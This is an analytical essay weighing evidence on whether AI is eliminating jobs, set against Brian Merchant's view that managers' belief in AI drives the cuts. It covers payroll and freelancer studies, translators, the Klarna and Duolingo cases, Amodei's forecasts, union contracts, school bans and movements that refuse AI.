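Payroll records don't rely on people guessing why they lost their jobs, and they cover enough workers to study particular occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and they affected the number of jobs more than pay.

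An Anthropic study offers more tentative support for the same conclusion. According to Christian's digest, *Which Jobs Are Most at Risk From AI?*, the study found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Reulet had raised this worry with Merchant, writing that he did not know how junior staff would become senior if the work that trained them was gone.

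Denmark is a strong counterexample. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on either, and ruled out average changes larger than about 1%. The occupations included journalists, teachers and software developers, but not translators or illustrators. Danish employers may also respond differently from American ones, and the data ended before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own.

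The wider American job market was weak enough to make any single explanation doubtful. California state senator McNerney (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, that the economy added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million the year before. He blames AI in part but admits that many economists also point to tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported in May 2026 that AI had become the leading reason companies gave for cutting jobs, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Such reports record only what companies choose to announce, so they cannot settle whether AI took over the work.

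Molly Kinder, who studies generative AI and work at the Brookings Institution, says in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that the labour market is mostly intact so far. She predicts a long period in which most jobs survive but losses fall heavily on some of the best-paid ones. The copywriters and translators in Merchant's series may be early cases of that pattern, though few of them were among the best paid.

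### The losses that job counts miss

Official statistics measure freelance work poorly. The main American household survey counts anyone who did at least an hour's paid work during the survey week as employed. A copywriter whose hours have fallen from forty a week to five still counts as employed, as does one whose rate has halved. Payroll records leave out most freelancers. If the technical translator had lived in the United States and answered Dixon's survey, he could truthfully have said that he had not lost a job.

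Online marketplaces have data that the official figures leave out. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most affected kinds of work, such as writing, took on 2% fewer jobs a month than others did, but their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, so counting jobs alone would have missed more than half of the lost earnings. Freelancers with a strong record of good work did no better than the rest.

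In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger drop in clients' job posts. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30%. After image generators became popular, posts for image-making work fell by 17%. Freelancers can partly make up for fewer posts by keeping existing clients, which may be why their earnings fell less than demand did.

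Both studies cover the early years of generative AI, when the models were far worse than they are now. They also cover platforms where clients often look for the cheapest offer, so an illustrator who works regularly for the same publishers might have fared better. Still, they compare thousands of freelancers with similar people in work less exposed to AI, so their findings don't depend on anyone's opinion about why freelancers lost work. Those findings support Merchant's claims about the trades he writes about most.

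In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about lost work. Of those who replied, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, while 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators said it had reduced their income. About 800 people replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to do so. Even if the true share of translators who had lost work were 18%, half the reported figure, it would be about six times Dixon's figure for American workers in general, although losing some work is much more common than losing a job.

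## Who is responsible for the job losses, and who should decide how AI is used

In his newsletter post *The "AI jobs apocalypse" is for the bosses* (2025), Merchant argued that talk of an unstoppable AI takeover mainly helps managers who want to cut staff. He used a layoff at the news site Business Insider as an example. The site laid off 21% of its staff on 29 May 2025, the day after Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Business Insider's chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that more than 70% of them already used ChatGPT regularly and that she wanted all of them to.

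Managers always want lower labour costs, but layoffs are awkward to defend. When executives and journalists keep repeating that AI will soon do most office work, a manager can present a cut as adapting to the inevitable. Merchant calls this widespread belief a permission structure, because it lets managers make cuts they might not otherwise make. The software does not have to be able to do the job, as long as the board or the client believes it soon will. He therefore blames the AI jobs crisis on managers' choices more than on technical progress. Managers can also use the threat of AI without dismissing anyone. In an interview with Hayes, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Merchant described bosses who hint that AI could replace anyone who asks for a raise.

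A permission structure is different from AI washing, which Merchant says even Sam Altman accuses companies of. In AI washing, a company misleadingly blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, so the practice itself causes no job losses. Merchant's argument depends on at least some cuts that would not have happened without the belief in AI, and those are harder to prove.

The Business Insider layoffs don't prove that managers are responsible for the job losses. Peng also said that the company had to withstand sharp drops in web traffic beyond its control, and a publisher losing readers would probably have cut staff anyway. AI may have contributed to those drops. Google now puts an AI-written answer at the top of many searches, and Merchant complained to Hayes that this keeps people from clicking through to the sites that supplied the information. If Business Insider lost readers this way,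 managers did help cause the layoffs, including some at Google.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, is a better example. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said it would replace contractors with AI. Merritt reported in Fortune that he conceded AI was imperfect but preferred "occasional small hits on quality" to adopting it too late. He was acting on what he expected AI to become, and perhaps on a fear that competitors would adopt it first.

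### Had the translation tools improved?

Merchant's August 2025 article on translators is his main evidence that belief in AI matters more than what it can do. He argued that translators' pay had collapsed although the tools had improved little. Agencies have always wanted to save money, so that motive can't explain why pay collapsed when it did. If the tools had barely changed either, the most likely explanation is that excitement about AI persuaded clients to stop paying for translators.

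How much the translation tools had improved depends on the text. The big jump came around 2016, when Google and others switched to neural networks, and within a few years a free website could translate a routine email from French quite well. For that sort of text, the difference between 2019 and 2025 may have been small. The tools improved more on harder material. In 2024 Kocmi and colleagues, who run the field's annual comparison of systems, found that a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was best or joint best in nine of eleven language pairs, though their paper's title includes the words "MT Is Not Solved Yet" (MT is machine translation).

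A small improvement in machine translation can have a large effect on translators' pay. If a client will accept a machine's draft once it has fewer than five serious errors a page, a translator could keep his job while the machine improves from twenty errors to six, then lose it when the machine reaches four. Businesses also take years to adopt new tools, so a collapse in 2024 may be a late response to an advance in 2017. The long decline in translation work before ChatGPT fits this explanation better than a sudden change in attitude. Agencies did choose to cut their rates, as Merchant says, but he puts too little blame on the technology that made that choice possible.

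### If the technology disappoints

Jon Bateman, who co-directs the technology programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, put an obvious objection to Merchant in July 2026. If companies are mostly using AI as an excuse and the technology then flops, the job cuts should end fairly quickly, because firms that fired people they needed will have to hire again.

Merchant replied that the market is badly distorted, not that AI is useless. As he and Bateman discussed, AI can write routine code, and nobody yet knows how much office work it will end up doing. But investors cover the AI companies' losses, as they covered Uber's for about a decade while it squeezed out competitors, so clients may be automating jobs at prices that won't last. Merchant also thought executives' enthusiasm for AI might already be fading, because companies had begun to worry about how much they were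 spending on it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, provides evidence for both Bateman and Merchant. It had announced that AI would replace 700 call-centre workers. According to an editor's note in Charter, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna was hiring people for customer support again because it had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Bateman expected this correction. But the new jobs were gigs in a pilot scheme, and the chatbot was still in use that August. Merchant says Klarna took the opportunity to replace salaried staff with cheaper, less secure contract labour. If so, a company can reverse a mistaken cut without restoring the salaried jobs it eliminated.

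Bateman's objection only applies if the technology disappoints, and lately it has been improving very fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

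That is still a poor record for a supplier, and a project with a clear brief is easier to hand over than a whole job. But a client can keep the good results and pay a person to do the rest. Managers who cut staff in 2025 because they expected AI to catch up were guessing, though they were right about some kinds of work.

Blaming individual managers for job losses also becomes less useful as AI improves. Managers still choose whether to dismiss people, but once a cheaper method works, those who decline to use it may lose customers to rivals who do. Merchant himself says that a translation company has a clear incentive to cut costs at its workers' expense. It therefore matters more whether a law or union contract binds all the competitors at once.

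### Amodei's forecast and Merchant's

Amodei thinks the cause lies in the technology. He said he spoke out in 2025 because he felt a "duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", according to Fortune (2025). In a June 2026 policy essay, he wrote that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). He had earlier predicted unemployment of 10 to 20%.

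Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs* noted that Amodei had begun to talk about AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole jobs, while Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). By September the company was again describing a possible 2030 with very fast growth and mass unemployment (Euronews, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment*, 2026). A calm labour market in 2026 does not refute a forecast that runs to 2030, but managers who cite the forecast today are citing something that hasn't happened.

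That same month, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that the apocalypse is "kind of" here, but that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI is "mostly making them miserable". His evidence was a report from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Mentions of AI in reviews had risen by 240% in a year, and 43% of those mentions were positive in 2026, compared with 81% in 2019, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*.

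The fall is large, but the reviewers are self-selected and don't represent the whole workforce, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) cautioned about Glassdoor data. The comparison with 2019 is especially weak because people who mentioned AI at work then were more likely to have chosen to work with it. A survey in Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) fits Merchant's explanation more closely. Only 16% of workers thought their company was adopting AI for real business value rather than because of hype or competitive pressure. The survey measures workers' opinions of their managers' motives, and those opinions may be unfair to some managers.

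The September version of Merchant's claim, which is about misery, is easier to defend than a prediction of mass unemployment. NPR reported that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, says the "Luddite idea" that AI will destroy jobs is "being disproven every single day". Even if he is right, workers could still be miserable. But "miserable" describes both a translator facing bankruptcy and a programmer bored with checking a chatbot's code, and the programmer's complaint is much less serious.

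Amodei and Merchant also want different remedies. Amodei proposes wage insurance for people whom AI pushes into lower-paid work, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff, and training. If AI permanently reduces demand for human labour, he would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a universal basic income. Under his plan, companies would still decide how to use AI and the state would compensate people for the results, whereas Merchant wants workers to take part in the decision.

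### A say for workers

Merchant thinks new technology turns out well only when workers have a real say in how employers introduce it. He finds the beginnings of this in the Luddites' time, when people called for a minimum wage and a tax on machine-made cloth, with part of the tax going to support workers. The tax would have let owners keep their machines but made them share the gains. That plan is surprisingly close to Amodei's basic income. Merchant goes further when he imagines new machines in small workshops that workers controlled.

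For now, Merchant recommends union contracts. He told Charter that an employer's good intentions are not enough, because a company that trusts its staff to choose their own tools can later lay some of them off and make the rest use AI to cover the extra work. One of his examples is the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico. Its contract requires management to give notice and negotiate before introducing AI that would seriously affect their work. Merchant says management broke the agreement. The contract gave the journalists a way to challenge this, and in late 2025 an arbitrator agreed with the union.

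Few workers have such a contract. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and freelancers are in an even weaker position because American competition law generally treats them as separate businesses. Illustrators who agreed on a minimum rate, for example, could be breaking the law. Merchant's remedy therefore works best for screenwriters and journalists who can bargain with an employer, and worst for the translators and copywriters whose losses he has documented most fully.

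New laws could cover some decisions about how AI is used. In September 2026 Merchant praised California's legislators, who had just passed 26 bills on AI and social media, while union leaders pressed the governor to sign protections against surveillance at work. Merchant is much vaguer about the longer term and admits that he has no finished programme. He told Hayes that he was interested in proposals for cooperatives or councils to decide how a technology is developed, and wondered whether a public body, run rather like a university, might control generative AI. His best historical example is the American car industry after the Second World War, where strong unions won workers a share of the gains from automation through good pay and pensions, but not much control over the machines.

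### Consumers, factories and China

Bateman pressed Merchant on who would pay for all this. Interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to book, and they tire so quickly that a client often needs two. A good translation device would greatly help anyone who can't afford interpreters. Merchant agreed that some uses are purely beneficial. He uses Google Translate in France, and in Japan he has ordered ramen by pointing a phone at the menu. No tourist would have hired an interpreter for either, so AI created a new market without taking work from anyone. He said he did not have the answer for cases where a company uses AI to undercut people already doing the work.

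His distinction is more useful than he made it sound. For example, the manual that used to cost €400 to translate now earns a post-editor €100. If the post-editor still needs eight hours, the machine has saved no labour, and everything the customer saves comes out of the translator's pay. If he needs only two hours, the machine has saved six hours' work, and he and the customer can share the gain. Translations that people buy for €100 but would never have bought for €400 are a further gain. Workers with a say over rates would have good reason to resist the eight-hour job at €100, but much less reason to resist the others.

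Bateman also suspects that some technologies are too productive to resist. He can imagine a world in which regulators had never let Uber operate, but not one in which families still made most cloth at home. Merchant answered that there was a middle way, with machines in workshops and somewhat less mass production, although he conceded that England's dependence on export markets complicated this. He found it very hard to say whether the Industrial Revolution was worth it.

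Later history supports Merchant more than this alternative does. Britain eventually restricted child labour, limited working hours and legalised unions, and its factories still produced cheap cloth. Bateman may therefore be right that nobody could have stopped the factory, but people could have changed the terms on which it operated, as Merchant argues. The reforms took decades, though, so they did little to help the framework knitters of 1812.

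Bateman asked whether a rival such as China might use AI without restraint and pull ahead, economically and militarily, if Americans restrained it. Merchant considers this argument at least 90% specious, a way for AI companies to win contracts and avoid regulation. When Bateman asked about the other 10%, Merchant pointed to America's use of AI in war and said he worried far more about systems that let soldiers avoid responsibility for killings.

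That is a fair criticism of American conduct, but it doesn't answer Bateman. A country can misuse a weapon and still have reason to fear a rival with a better one. Merchant could have given a better answer, that most of what he proposes would hardly affect the race. A contract that stopped an agency from cutting its translators' rates would not slow a military laboratory. It might send some work to agencies abroad, which is an ordinary problem for labour law. The China argument is much stronger against his support for people trying to stop data centres.

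### Refusing AI altogether

Merchant increasingly reports on people who want no AI at all in some part of life, and he sometimes joins them. In his column on refusal, he made an argument that better models don't weaken. He asked whether people want AI to produce journalism, look after stores of knowledge and make art, "Even if it can?" If not, he wrote, it makes sense to ban AI-generated content from Wikipedia, publishing and video games.

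Schools have gone furthest in restricting AI. In early September 2026, New York City banned pupils below high school from using it for at least a year. The ban covers about 600,000 children, roughly two-thirds of the city's public school pupils. Teachers may not use AI to grade assignments, and high-school students may use it only in specific cases. Parents had campaigned for a moratorium, and their coalition, PACES, reported in a newsletter that local education councils had passed resolutions in favour. Merchant wrote "This is how it's done", and said he didn't know why the city had not made the ban permanent.

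A ban in schools is compatible with his claim that Luddites don't oppose technology as such, because it covers only one use. A permanent ban is harder to justify on those terms. If people should judge a technology by its effects, they should be willing to reconsider it when the effects change, and a one-year rule sets a date for doing so. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah et al., 2026) gives some reason to expect little from reconsidering. It describes a century of classroom technology, from film to online courses, in which excitement led to limited results. That record justifies making AI companies prove their case to schools, but it can't show that they never will.

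The Luddite Tribunals, public events Merchant has helped run, follow his definition more closely. A panel debates whether a particular device harms or benefits society, and if the vote goes against it, someone smashes it with a hammer. A Ring doorbell camera was an easy case, while a laptop led to a long argument. Generative AI is harder still for him. He told Hayes there was some merit in calling it inherently exploitative in its current form, because companies built most of these systems from other people's work. But he also accepts that some uses hurt nobody, and Hayes mentioned a language model that Māori people control and use to preserve their language. If the way a company trained a model taints every use of it, separating the machine from its uses no longer helps, and Merchant has not said which view he would give up.

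Some critics, including the reviewer in Salmagundi, think refusal can't work because AI is too convenient. Even writers sympathetic to refusal see the difficulty. In a podcast from the University of Minnesota Press, the media theorist Sarah Sharma asked whether people who give up their phones change the world they live in, since everyone around them still uses one. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing machines, said computers are now so widespread that it is hard to think outside them. He supports refusal but thinks it needs collective action. Merchant largely agrees, calling refusal "step one".

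Collective refusal has had some success. Merchant told Hayes that at one point about 30% of the data centre projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled, and that campaigners in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, stopped one project and then won a citywide ban. The figure leaves out projects that nobody fought, and developers can often build elsewhere, but the Monterey Park campaigners did keep the data centre out of their town. New York's schools have a harder task, because a child barred from using a chatbot in class can still ask one to do the homework.
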